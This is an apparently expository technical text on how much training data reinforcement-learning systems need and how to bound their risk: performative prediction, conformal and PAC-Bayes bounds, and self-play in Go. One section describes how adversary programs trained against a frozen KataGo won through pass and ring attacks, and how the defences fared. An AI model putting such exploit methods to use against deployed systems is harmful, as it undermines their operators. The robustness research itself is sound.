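An accurate simulator of one hospital provides little evidence about another. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) measured how many settings a policy must train in to perform well in new ones. Their benchmark, Procgen, consists of 16 games that generate new levels automatically. They trained policies for 200 million steps each on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, then tested them on new levels.

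Policies trained on small sets of levels did much worse on new levels in almost every game, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. Too few training steps didn't cause the gap, since a policy trained on 500 levels averaged 400,000 steps on each. In another experiment, the levels always came in the same order. The policies became competent at the first several and seemed to be making progress, but when the order was random, it became clear that they had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

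These figures are specific to 2019 methods and to levels drawn from the same generator as the training set. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on different kinds of problem, using 400 environments, each a program that generates puzzles or mathematical problems and checks the answers. Training on more environments consistently improved results on 50 that were kept out of training. In a separate test, training on all 400 raised one model's average score on six outside benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points, while continuing its original training raised the score by only 0.49 points and used more than three times the computing power.

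The problems also change as the model improves. When the model answers at least 90% of the hardest current problems correctly, the program makes them harder, and eventually drops the easiest. Late training data may therefore contain no easy problems, so a team should check that the final model can still solve them.

Longer training can make performance in new environments worse. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that during reinforcement learning, language-model agents improved in their training environments while their scores in unseen ones fell. Training scores can miss such a decline, so developers need results from held-out environments at several points in training, in addition to the hidden verification data.

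### Retraining until nothing changes

Some systems also retrain on data they have influenced. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change what they predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that model would produce.

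Retraining may never converge. Suppose a model predicts whether the kitchen corridor will be congested, and a fleet of robots uses its predictions to choose routes. If the model predicts congestion, the robots stay away and the corridor is clear. A model retrained on that data predicts a clear corridor, so all the robots go there, and the next model predicts congestion again.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if s < γ/β, where s is how far the data can shift per unit of change in the model, γ measures how strongly the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how fast its gradient changes. Under a further condition on the loss, stable and optimal models are also close together when s is small. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the convergence guarantee no longer holds if any of its assumptions fails. Most neural networks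 don't satisfy the curvature assumption.

A simplified version of their coin example shows how stable and optimal models differ. Suppose a bank predicts a repayment probability p, and its decision makes the true probability 0.7 + 0.25(p − 0.5). Starting from p = 0.5, repeated retraining gives 0.70, 0.75 and 0.7625, approaching a stable model at 0.767, where the prediction matches the true probability. Yet p = 0.9 has a lower average squared error, 0.170 instead of 0.179, although only 80% of borrowers then repay. The higher prediction scores better because it makes repayment more common, and therefore easier to predict. A bank that needs accurate probabilities might still prefer the stable model, so developers have to define a good model before claiming to have one. The prediction here changes the outcome itself, whereas in feedback covariate shift the learner's choices change only which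 inputs appear.

A stable model can also be the worst one possible. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss on the data it generates. A later overview, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes how to test for stability by collecting data under current conditions, retraining, and checking whether the new model does better on that data. A model can pass this test even if a better model exists that would have produced different data. For example, a hospital robot that always turns left would pass because its log contains no right turns. Its developers would have to send it right, along the kitchen route, to find out whether that route is better.

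## Risk bounds from data the learner influenced

Once the developers send the hospital robot along the kitchen route, they will want to know how often it fails there. Suppose half of all trips on that route fail. If the robot's first trip fails, training makes it avoid the route permanently. If the first trip succeeds, the robot makes nine more. Half the time, the log contains a single trip and the recorded failure rate is 100%. The other half, the log contains ten trips and the recorded failure rate averages 45%. Over many repeats of training, the recorded rate averages 72.5%, although the true rate is 50%.

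Each trip was a fair draw, but the result of the first determined whether the robot made any more. Ordinary confidence bounds assume that the number of trials does not depend on their results. Fixing the number of visits in advance avoids this problem, because the robot must then go back whatever happened the first time.

This bias overstates the risk, but choosing the best of several policies understates it. Suppose training produces 20 policies that each fail on 5% of trips, and the team tests each one on 100 trips and keeps the one with the fewest failures. That policy will show about 1.4 failures on average, less than a third of its true failure rate. Each of the 20 estimates is unbiased on its own, but selecting the lowest introduces a bias that decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. AMLAS-RL lets a team train several candidates and keep the best, so the team cannot use the same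 internal test both to choose a policy and to measure its failure rate.

### Testing a frozen policy

The simplest remedy is to freeze the policy and run new trials. Nobody may use these trials to train or choose the policy, and each must start from a situation drawn independently from one distribution. The team can then ignore how the policy learned. If the policy fails with probability p, all n trials succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

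p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the policy fails on at most about 0.1% of trips. One failure in 3,000 raises the bound to about 0.16%. A team that expects one failure would need to plan about 4,740 trials to claim 0.1%.

The team has to set the number of trials before it starts. A policy that fails on 5% of trips completes 59 in a row slightly less than 5% of the time, so 59 clean trips are decent evidence of a lower failure rate. But if the team keeps driving until it sees 59 clean trips in a row, even this policy will eventually pass, after about 390 trips on average. Retraining after a failed test and trying again causes a similar problem, since each attempt gives a bad policy another chance to pass by luck.

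A team can legitimately test several policies and choose one afterwards if the risk bound accounts for that choice. If each of 20 policies completes 3,000 clean trials, the team can divide the permitted 5% error among them, which raises the bound to about 0.2%.

The bound applies only to the distribution the trials were drawn from. Suppose all 3,000 took place on weekdays and Saturdays, and Sundays account for a seventh of real trips. The robot could fail on every Sunday trip, which would make its overall failure rate about 14%. If the trials include Sundays in proportion, the bound holds for the overall failure rate. But only about 430 trials then fall on a Sunday, so even if they all succeed, the bound for Sundays alone is 0.7%.

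Running new trials on hardware costs much more than running them in a simulator, and it may be dangerous if the policy is untested. Teams therefore also look for ways to reuse data from policies they have already run.

### Reweighting old data

Importance weighting uses data that an old policy collected to estimate how a new one would perform. Let x be the situation, a the action and ℓ(x, a) the loss, for example 1 for a failed trip and 0 for a success. If π₀ is the old policy and π the new one, then

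E_π[ℓ(x, a)] = E_π₀[(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) · ℓ(x, a)].

Suppose the old policy turns left on 95% of trips and right on the other 5%. If 1% of left trips and 4% of right trips fail, its overall failure rate is 1.15%. A new policy that turns each way half the time would fail on 2.5% of trips. The team gets that figure from the old data by using the same weights as for the effective sample size, about 0.53 for a left trip and 10 for a right trip. The weighted failure rate is 0.95 × 0.53 × 1% + 0.05 × 10 × 4%, which is 2.5%.

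The team needs both policies' action probabilities, and the old policy must have given some probability to every action the new one might take. The team does not need to know how the hospital responds to each turn, because the probabilities of those responses are the same under both policies and cancel out of the ratio.

Over a long rollout, the ratios again multiply. If the new policy makes each recorded action 1.1 times as probable as the old one did, the weight after 100 steps is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. If the ratio is 0.9 throughout, the weight is about 0.00003. The estimate is still right on average, but a single rollout can largely determine its value. If the log happens to be missing the failures that would have enormous weights, the estimated risk will be far too low.

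Capping the weights is a common way to limit this. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, point out that when rewards are never negative, a cap can only lower the estimated reward, so a lower bound on reward stays valid. Capping the weights of failures also lowers the estimated failure rate, which makes a policy look safer than it is. A team that wants to cap weights should instead estimate the success rate and subtract it from 1.

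### Feedback covariate shift

Reweighting in this form assumes that someone chose the new policy without looking at the old data. A learner changes its policy because of that data and then collects more. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, called this feedback covariate shift. They define a single round of it in three steps:

1. The training data consists of inputs and their outcomes, drawn independently from one distribution.
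2. This data determines a new distribution of inputs.
3. The next input comes from the new distribution, and its outcome depends on the input in the same way as before.

In ordinary covariate shift, the new distribution would have been the same whatever the training data had contained.

The main example is an engineer who measures how brightly some proteins glow, fits a model to the measurements and uses the model to design a brighter protein. Each protein has a fixed brightness, but the choice of the next protein depends on the measurements, including their errors. If one reading came out too high by chance, the engineer will tend to choose similar proteins, and the model's predictions for them will be too high.

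Fannjiang and colleagues adapt conformal prediction, which uses a model's errors on known data to build a range that should contain the next outcome. The standard version counts every error equally. This is valid if the old and new data points were equally likely to arrive in any order, which is not true here. Their version therefore weights each old data point by how likely the learner would have been to choose it next if the actual next point had taken its place in the training set. Even in favourable cases, this requires fitting one more model than there are data points. Averaged over repeats of the whole process, a 90% range contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time, however small the data set.

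A team with plenty of data can avoid the refitting by training the model on one part of the data and using the rest only to measure the model's errors. Once training is over, the held-out data is independent of the next input, so ordinary importance weights are enough.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to many rounds, where each new input can depend on everything collected so far. Computing the exact weights requires summing over the orders in which the data could have arrived. With 32 initial data points and five rounds, the sum has around 52 million terms, so in practice Prinster, Stanton and colleagues consider only the most recent rounds.

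They tested this shortcut on five rounds of simulated protein design, repeated 1,000 times. Their ranges met the coverage target in every round, while the single-round method missed it in rounds two, three and four. When the model was a neural network, some of the ranges were infinitely wide, so they were valid but gave no information.

These ranges hold for whatever policy is already in use. If a team compares the ranges of several policies and picks the best, the optimizer's curse applies again.

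### Choosing a policy and bounding its risk together

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, include the choice in the calculation. Developers first state the risk α they will accept. They also need a safe policy π₀ whose true risk is no higher than α, such as the policy already in service. They run the safe policy to collect calibration data, which records each situation, the action taken and whether it went wrong. Separately, they train an optimised policy π by any method they like.

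The procedure blends the two policies by capping the likelihood ratio π/π₀ at a value β. The blended policy chooses each action with probability proportional to

min(π(a | x), β · π₀(a | x)).

The blended policy matches the safe policy when β is very small and the optimised policy when β is very large. Suppose the safe policy turns right on 5% of trips and the optimised policy on 80%. With β = 4, the right turn has weight min(0.8, 4 × 0.05) = 0.2 and the left turn has weight min(0.2, 4 × 0.95) = 0.2, so after normalising, the blended policy turns each way half the time.

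The program starts its search for β at the most cautious value. At each value, it reweights the calibration data to estimate the blended policy's risk. It also adds an imaginary trip with the worst possible outcome and the largest possible weight, to allow for the trip that has not happened yet. It keeps the last value of β before the estimate exceeds α.

In another example, α is 2.5% and the 2,000 calibration trips include 19 failures in 1,900 left turns and 4 in 100 right turns. The failure rates are again 1% and 4%, so with unlimited data β could rise to 4. The imaginary failure limits β to about 2.4, and the robot turns right on 37.5% of trips.

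The robot uses rejection sampling to follow the blended policy. The optimised policy proposes a turn, and the program accepts every left turn but only 15% of right turns (2.4 × 0.05 / 0.8), drawing again after each rejection. Rejection sampling is especially useful for language models, because rescaling the probabilities directly would require summing them over every possible response.

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected risk of the chosen policy is at most

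α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where B is the worst possible loss and ε measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if one calibration point were different. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.118.

One of the paper's three main experiments tests the underlying calibration method without changing a policy. It filters the claims in GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions, and the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, this share stayed at or below every target, and the filter kept at least as many true claims as rival methods did.

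Another experiment used active learning, in which a model picks the data points it will train on next. The researchers marked some points as infeasible and allowed the learner a 20% risk of choosing them. On three data sets, covering robot-arm movement, aerofoils and healthcare use, the learner stayed within that limit while its test error fell. In some cases its error was lower than an uncontrolled learner's.

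In the third experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a synthetic version of biological sequence design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the feasibility rules. The cap controlled this rate, and with α somewhat above 60%, the search slightly outperformed the uncontrolled version, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

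A 60% failure rate may be tolerable when a failure wastes one laboratory test, but a hospital might want 0.1%. If the largest weight is 10, a team needs about 10,000 calibration trips to reach that level, even if none of them fails, because the bound still counts the imaginary failure. The proof also requires exact weights, whereas the experiments use approximations, and it requires situations to keep coming from the same distribution. It assumes that the starting policy is safe, and the natural way to check this is to run fresh trials of that policy.

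### From average risk to high probability

A guarantee about expected risk can hold even when some calibration sets lead to a policy with much higher risk. If nine calibration sets in ten lead to a policy with 5% risk and the tenth leads to one with 55%, the expected risk is 10%. A team with a 10% limit cannot tell whether its own policy is the one with 55% risk. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim for a stricter guarantee, that the deployed policy's risk exceeds α with probability at most δ.

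They also improve the approximate weights. Their program fills a table with the probability of each data point's action under each round's policy, using one row per policy and one column per data point. It then rescales the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to 1, and uses the last row as the weights. This procedure, the Sinkhorn algorithm, accounts for the fact that each data point occupies exactly one place in the sequence, without listing all the possible orders.

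To allow for the choice of policy, Guo and colleagues add a safety margin large enough for all the candidates at once. They multiply each data point's contribution to the estimation error by a random number, add up the results for each candidate and record the largest total. They repeat this many times to estimate how large the worst error is likely to be. With δ = 10%, the margin is the value that 90% of these largest totals fall below. The team may deploy a candidate only if its estimated risk plus the margin is at most α, and otherwise uses a known safe policy.

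The guarantee is asymptotic. The probability of exceeding α is at most δ in the limit of infinitely many rounds, but the theorem gives no bound for an early round such as the tenth, when the learner has little data and protection matters most. The theorem also requires a fixed, finite list of candidates, a minimum probability for every action, and data-collecting policies that stabilize over time.

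The evidence for early rounds must therefore come from experiments. In a breast-cancer diagnosis task, the learner started with 50 examples and added 20 per round, with a limit of 4% on missed cancers. In a stock-picking task, it started with 300 examples and added 50 per round, with a limit of 10% on the probability of choosing the worst investment. With δ = 10%, the method controlled risk as intended on both tasks over 500 runs. The paper's two question-answering experiments provide less evidence about feedback, because one used a fixed sequence of models and the other never updated its policy.

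### Counting environments instead of steps

Another approach avoids the dependence between steps by treating each rollout as one sample. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) draw N environments independently, such as rooms with different obstacles. They run a policy in each one and assign the whole rollout a single loss between 0 and 1. Because the environments are independent, statistical methods for independent samples apply even though the steps within a rollout depend on one another.

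The team still chooses its policy by looking at these costs. PAC-Bayes theory allows for this by certifying a probability distribution over policies, as Steier explains, instead of a single policy. Before seeing any of the environments, the team fixes a starting distribution P₀, called the prior. After training it has a new distribution P, the posterior, from which it draws the policy that the robot will use. With probability at least 1 − δ,

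expected cost in new environments ≤ average cost in the N environments + √[(KL(P ‖ P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)].

The KL divergence loosens the bound to account for the choice, and it grows as training moves the posterior away from the prior. If the prior is uniform over 50 policies, the divergence is at most ln 50, or about 3.9. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the square-root term is then at most 0.08, even if the team puts all its probability on the best-looking policy.

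Majumdar and colleagues tested this on a simulated ground vehicle driving among 20 to 40 cylinders, with 50 candidate steering rules and a loss of 1 for a collision. With 1,000 training environments, a tighter version of the formula gave an upper bound of 12.1% on the collision rate. The rate measured in 100,000 new environments was about 8.8%. With only 100 training environments, the bound rose to 17.8% but the measured rate was 8.7%, so the smaller sample loosened the bound and hardly changed how often the vehicle collided.

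They also flew a small drone through real obstacles after training in 1,000 simulated environments. The bound guaranteed a success rate of at least 88.6%, and 18 of 20 flights succeeded. Those 20 flights alone would support a lower bound of only about 72% with 95% confidence. The 88.6% figure depends on the simulator and its environments matching real flight conditions.

The environments also have to be independent of the learner. A training programme that makes its levels harder as the policy improves violates this condition, although the developers could compute the bound afterwards on a separate set of environments. If the real environments differ from the training ones by a known amount, an extension of the bound still applies. In one test with a shift towards larger obstacles, a bound computed from 5,000 environments guaranteed 80.3% success, and the measured rate was about 91.8%. The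 researchers could calculate the size of that shift because they had written the formulas for the obstacles, but there is no such formula for a hospital.

Zitouni and colleagues instead keep the steps and account for their dependence. Their penalty grows with the square root of the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the robot's state stops depending on where it started. On four simulated movement tasks, their bounds became tighter as training went on. But a team has to estimate the mixing time, and if it uses 10 when the true value is 1,000, the penalty is ten times too small. A team could easily make such a mistake from a week's log if wards close for a month at a time.

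### The claims these bounds support

A safety case has to word each result carefully, because the guarantees differ in what they average over and what they assume.

| Method | Claim it supports | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh trials of a frozen policy | With 95% confidence, this policy's failure rate is below a stated limit | Independent trials drawn from the conditions of use |
| Importance weighting | The estimate equals the new policy's risk on average | The old policy tried everything the new one does, and the new policy was chosen without this data |
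| Conformal policy control | Averaged over calibration sets, the chosen policy's risk is close to α or lower | A safe starting policy, exact weights and stable conditions |
| The method of Guo and colleagues | After enough rounds, the risk exceeds α with probability of about δ or less | A fixed list of candidates and policies that settle down |
| PAC-Bayes control | With probability at least 1 − δ, the average cost over policies and new environments is below a stated limit | Environments drawn independently from the conditions of use |

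All these claims are about a policy's risk, and none shows that the training data was complete. Suppose the hospital robot never drove fast on a wet floor during training and now crashes whenever it drives that way. If such drives make up 0.05% of its trips, it can still meet a risk limit of 0.1%. A robot could also handle wet floors well without having trained on them, if a cautious braking rule happens to work there too.

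A team can bound the risk of a particular hazard, such as driving fast on a wet floor, by running 3,000 trials that all include it. The trials provide strong evidence about the finished policy. But if the robot skids, the developers cannot tell from the result whether the cause was missing data, a badly designed reward or the wrong friction value in the simulator.

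## Self-play and the choice of opponents

Trials that all include a specific hazard can show how often a policy fails there, but someone has to identify the hazard first. In a two-player game, a program can help find such hazards. Developers freeze the policy, train an opponent to beat it, and study how the opponent wins. In self-play, this also tests the training data, because the learner's opponents during training determine which situations the data contains.

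### Training against copies of oneself

KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, learns by self-play. Its developer explains the process in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network takes a board position and estimates which moves are plausible and how likely each player is to win. A search then plays out the plausible moves and corrects those estimates, so the two together play better than the network alone. The program plays many games against itself this way, training adjusts the network to predict the stronger play, and the cycle repeats. According to KataGo's training site, a run that began in November 2020 has generated about 95 million games.

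Self-play creates a curriculum because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. A beginner that played only professionals would lose every game, and the results would contain little information about which of its moves were good. It wins about half its games against a copy of itself, and the games get harder as it improves.

In self-play, the occupancy distribution depends on two policies, and both come from the same network. If a position arises only after a move that neither copy would choose, it will be rare in the log however many games they play. A completeness requirement therefore has to specify which opponents the system will face, just as the road-sign requirements had to cover fog.

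A learner's wins against its own recent versions are also weak evidence of progress. Suppose a learner plays rock-paper-scissors and trains only against its latest version, which always plays rock. The learner switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it in every game, but after three rounds the policy is back where it started. KataGo's site rates each network against a variety of others "to avoid rock-paper-scissors", and says the ratings may still be slightly inflated because KataGo networks play only one another.

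### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how much a best-responding opponent can gain against a fixed strategy. If V(μ, ν) is the learner's expected score when it plays μ and its opponent plays ν, and V* is its score when both play perfectly, then

exploitability(μ) = V* − min over ν of V(μ, ν).

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, V* is 0. "Always rock" scores −1 against paper, so its exploitability is 1, as is that of "always paper" and "always scissors". The three rounds of training therefore did not reduce exploitability. A player that chooses each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. The log of the three rounds contains exactly that mixture, although no single version played that way. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) points out that some idealised forms of self-play do converge to an unexploitable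 strategy.

Researchers can calculate a policy's exploitability exactly only in small games. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so they instead train an opponent to beat the policy, and the opponent's winnings give a lower bound on exploitability. If the opponent loses, the policy may be sound, or the opponent may have trained too briefly or in the wrong way.

Searching for a best response to the policy is the most direct test of completeness available for a game. Unlike a coverage metric, it does not require anyone to decide beforehand which features to group positions by. Once the policy is frozen, it is part of the opponent's environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can do the search. Each win by the opponent shows a reachable situation that the policy handles badly. The developers still have to look for similar situations in the training log, because a policy can also lose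 when its network is too small or its search too shallow.

### What data a two-player game requires

Suppose developers want to use a fixed log of games to compute a strategy that nobody can exploit. This means finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. With one player, it is enough for the log to cover everything the best policy does. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, prove that with two players, covering everything the equilibrium strategies do is not enough.

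Their counterexample is a game in which each player moves once. The table shows what the learner receives from its opponent, so the learner wants a high number and the opponent wants a low one.

| | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Learner plays 2 | no data | 0.75 |

If the missing value is 0, the equilibrium is for both to play 1. The learner would drop from 0.25 to 0 by switching to 2, and the opponent would lose 0.50 by switching. If the missing value is 1, the equilibrium is for both to play 2. A log with a million samples of each equilibrium could still be compatible with either game. Cui and Du measure the result as the sum of what each player could gain by deviating, and prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than 0.25 in both games, however much data of this kind it has.

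In both games, the missing cell is the result of one player leaving the equilibrium while the other stays, with the learner leaving in the first game and the opponent in the second. Cui and Du's condition, unilateral coverage, requires the log to include everything that can happen when one player follows an equilibrium strategy and the other does anything. They show that this is enough, and that no weaker condition on the data is enough for every game.

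They also extend the concentrability coefficient to this setting. C* is its value for the one-sided pair that the data represents worst. For a game in which the players take turns, with S states, H steps and n recorded games, the combined gain from deviating is at most of the order

√(C* · S · H³ / n),

once n is large enough. Halving the gain takes four times as many games, and a log with ten times the C* needs ten times as many. With 10¹⁷² positions the formula cannot help anyone plan a training run for Go.

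The coverage condition is more useful than the formula. "Anything at all" includes opponents who play absurdly, and two strong copies of one program rarely produce such games. Cui and Du's learner has only its log, whereas KataGo also has the rules and can calculate the result of moves absent from its training data. But its search examines only a tiny part of the possible continuations, and the network has to evaluate the positions where the search stops.

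### How weak players beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues looked for such opponents by training adversary programs to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Each adversary learned only from its own moves. During search, it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. It first played early versions of KataGo, then moved to stronger ones with more search as it started winning.

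The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. They then trained a second adversary, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

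The ring adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was using enough search to play far above the level of the best humans. If the players took each colour equally often, a perfect player would win at least half its games, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so the three form a rock-paper-scissors cycle that includes a superhuman program. Some researchers had argued that games like Go contain fewer such cycles as players get stronger.

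The weakness also appeared in two other strong programs. Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert could win even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

### Three defences

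KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023. After further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against that network, at a much higher level of search.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, which had played more than twice as many of these games. They also tested two other defences. The first alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, and the researchers then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which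 can relate distant points directly. The first three results below are from Wang and colleagues, and the rest are from Tseng and colleagues.

| Program attacked | Attack | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no training on rings | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| The same | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2023 | Ring, after more training | 4,096 | 47% |
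| KataGo in December 2023 | Ring, after more training | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo in May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring around a small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| The same | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and the 4% result shows that extra search sometimes defeats an attack. But they protected KataGo mainly against attacks it had already faced. After nine rounds it beat all eight earlier adversaries, but then lost to variants that a human would find no harder to counter than the earlier attacks. Beating known attacks is therefore poor evidence of completeness, for the same reason that developers should not see verification data.

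Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. They reached this view mostly by elimination, after ruling out convolutional networks as the cause, and did not train a program another way for comparison. KataGo's developer gives a more detailed explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*. Rings are rare in self-play, so the network has too little data to learn them well, and what it learns about ordinary groups of stones does not carry over. Rings also come in an enormous number of kinds, depending on their size, the eyes (enclosed empty points) they contain, and the groups inside and outside them. An adversary tends to settle on the first kind that works, so one successful attack reveals little about how many others exist.

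The gift attack exposes a different gap in the self-play data. KataGo gives away two stones and expects to capture one back, but a rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. According to the developer's comment, this arrangement of stones is fairly common in real games but usually harmless, and the exact form of the rule almost never affects the best move. The network's predictions in these positions do not change when the rule does. The self-play games contained the arrangement and the rule but very few cases in which the two mattered together, just as the photographs of wolves lacked a wolf on grass.

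### The weakness since 2024

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional and transformer layers. They tested their networks on 24 recorded games from the ring adversary, and the estimated probability of a successful attack fell from 70.44% with convolutional layers alone to 23.91% with both kinds. Both networks had trained on the same million games between strong human players, so architecture can help without any change to the data. The result also weakens the case against self-play, since a network that learned from human games had the same weakness, perhaps because strong humans seldom build rings either. However, a fixed set of recorded attacks is an easier test than a new adversary. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost only 2.5% of games to the original adversary, at a low level of search, but 78% to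 one trained against it.

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly because contributors have added examples by hand. Wu still considers the underlying problem unsolved, since the examples will never cover every combination of ring size and surrounding groups.

In August 2026, the Chinese professional Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by deliberately playing messy, apparently foolish moves, even after giving the program nine stones. 凤凰网's report, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), gives no game records and does not identify a current network, so the remark is only weak evidence that the problem persists, though it fits Wu's account.

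### Widening the set of opponents

A learner can avoid the rock-paper-scissors trap by training against many opponents instead of its latest copy. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a general method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It maintains a growing population of policies and repeats four steps:

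1. Play the policies against one another and record the average results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game and compute how often each policy should appear in a mixture, for example at a Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a new policy to beat opponents drawn from that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the population.

Suppose the population starts with "always rock". The best response is paper. With only rock and paper available, the equilibrium is to always play paper, so the next response is scissors. With all three available, the equilibrium is an equal mixture, which no new policy can beat. Simple self-play would have discarded rock when it found paper. Lanctot and colleagues note that training only against the latest opponent is the special case of PSRO in which the latest policy gets all the weight.

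PSRO can drift back towards that case. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) describes a variant in which a language model writes each new policy as computer code. The paper suggests that the equilibrium often puts most of its weight on the newest policy, so the next one may beat that policy but remain brittle against the rest. To address this, Lanctot and colleagues give every policy in the population some minimum probability, a rule that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, also describes.

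League training, which produced a program that beat professional players of the video game StarCraft, trains exploiters alongside the main agent. An exploiter's only task is to beat the main agent or the league as a whole. Wang and colleagues' adversary played a similar role, but only after its target had finished training. League training can require a lot of computing power. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) used PSRO to build up a population of simulated football teams and then switched to league training, but to save computing power it left out the exploiters that target the whole league.

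Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues suggest population methods as a possible defence for Go, but measurements from smaller games are discouraging. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) compared the exploitability of several methods in games such as phantom tic-tac-toe, in which players cannot see each other's moves. PSRO, a population method, did poorly on three of the games. On a small version of dark hex, a board game with hidden moves, PSRO with several of its settings found an equilibrium for some random seeds but not others. Generic policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to make well-rewarded actions more likely, had the lowest exploitability overall. A large population of opponents therefore does not prove that exploitability is low, so a developer has to measure it.

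A developer also needs more than low exploitability. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, the best version of *Code-Space Response Oracles* had an exploitability of 25.2, give or take 20.3, against a fixed population of opponents. An older learning program had a lower exploitability of 8.6, but it won almost nothing from that population and had a lower combined score than a bot that moved at random. Random play can't be exploited in this game, but it never takes advantage of a weak opponent. A team should decide whether it needs a program that is hard to exploit or one that exploits weak opponents before choosing training opponents.

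Finding many different weaknesses may also require a different kind of search. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for varied game situations where a policy makes mistakes, without training an adversary. This could make the search less likely to stop at the first flaw, and a team could use the situations MADRID finds as starting positions for more training.

### Language models that set their own tasks

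Language models can generate their training problems in a similar way. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains a model by having it play multi-turn, text-based zero-sum games against itself. Its developers chose the games from an existing collection called TextArena. The rules limit which situations can occur, but which ones do occur depends on how the model plays. For example, in a card game, a model that never bluffs gives its copy no practice against bluffing.

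*Absolute Zero*, also from 2025, goes further, because the model writes the tasks as well as solving them. Each task concerns a short program, its input and its output. In deduction tasks the model works out the output, in abduction tasks it finds an input that would produce a given output, and in induction tasks it writes the program from examples. Before training, the model writes a small stock of tasks. In each later round, it is given some earlier tasks and writes a new one. The training system then runs the proposed code, which supplies the answer, and adds the task to the stock if the code works, is safe and gives the same output every time.

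Several things limit the range of these tasks. The model can only propose tasks it already has some probability of writing, and it writes all of the first ones itself. The code runner excludes anything without a fixed, computable answer, so a model could complete millions of tasks without ever judging whether a letter to a patient is polite. Earlier tasks also influence later ones, because the program shows them to the model as examples. If 1% of the stored tasks concern calendar dates and each prompt includes six tasks drawn at random, about 94% of prompts will contain no example with dates. The model may still write one, but the acceptance test doesn't require it to, because it checks only whether each task is valid.

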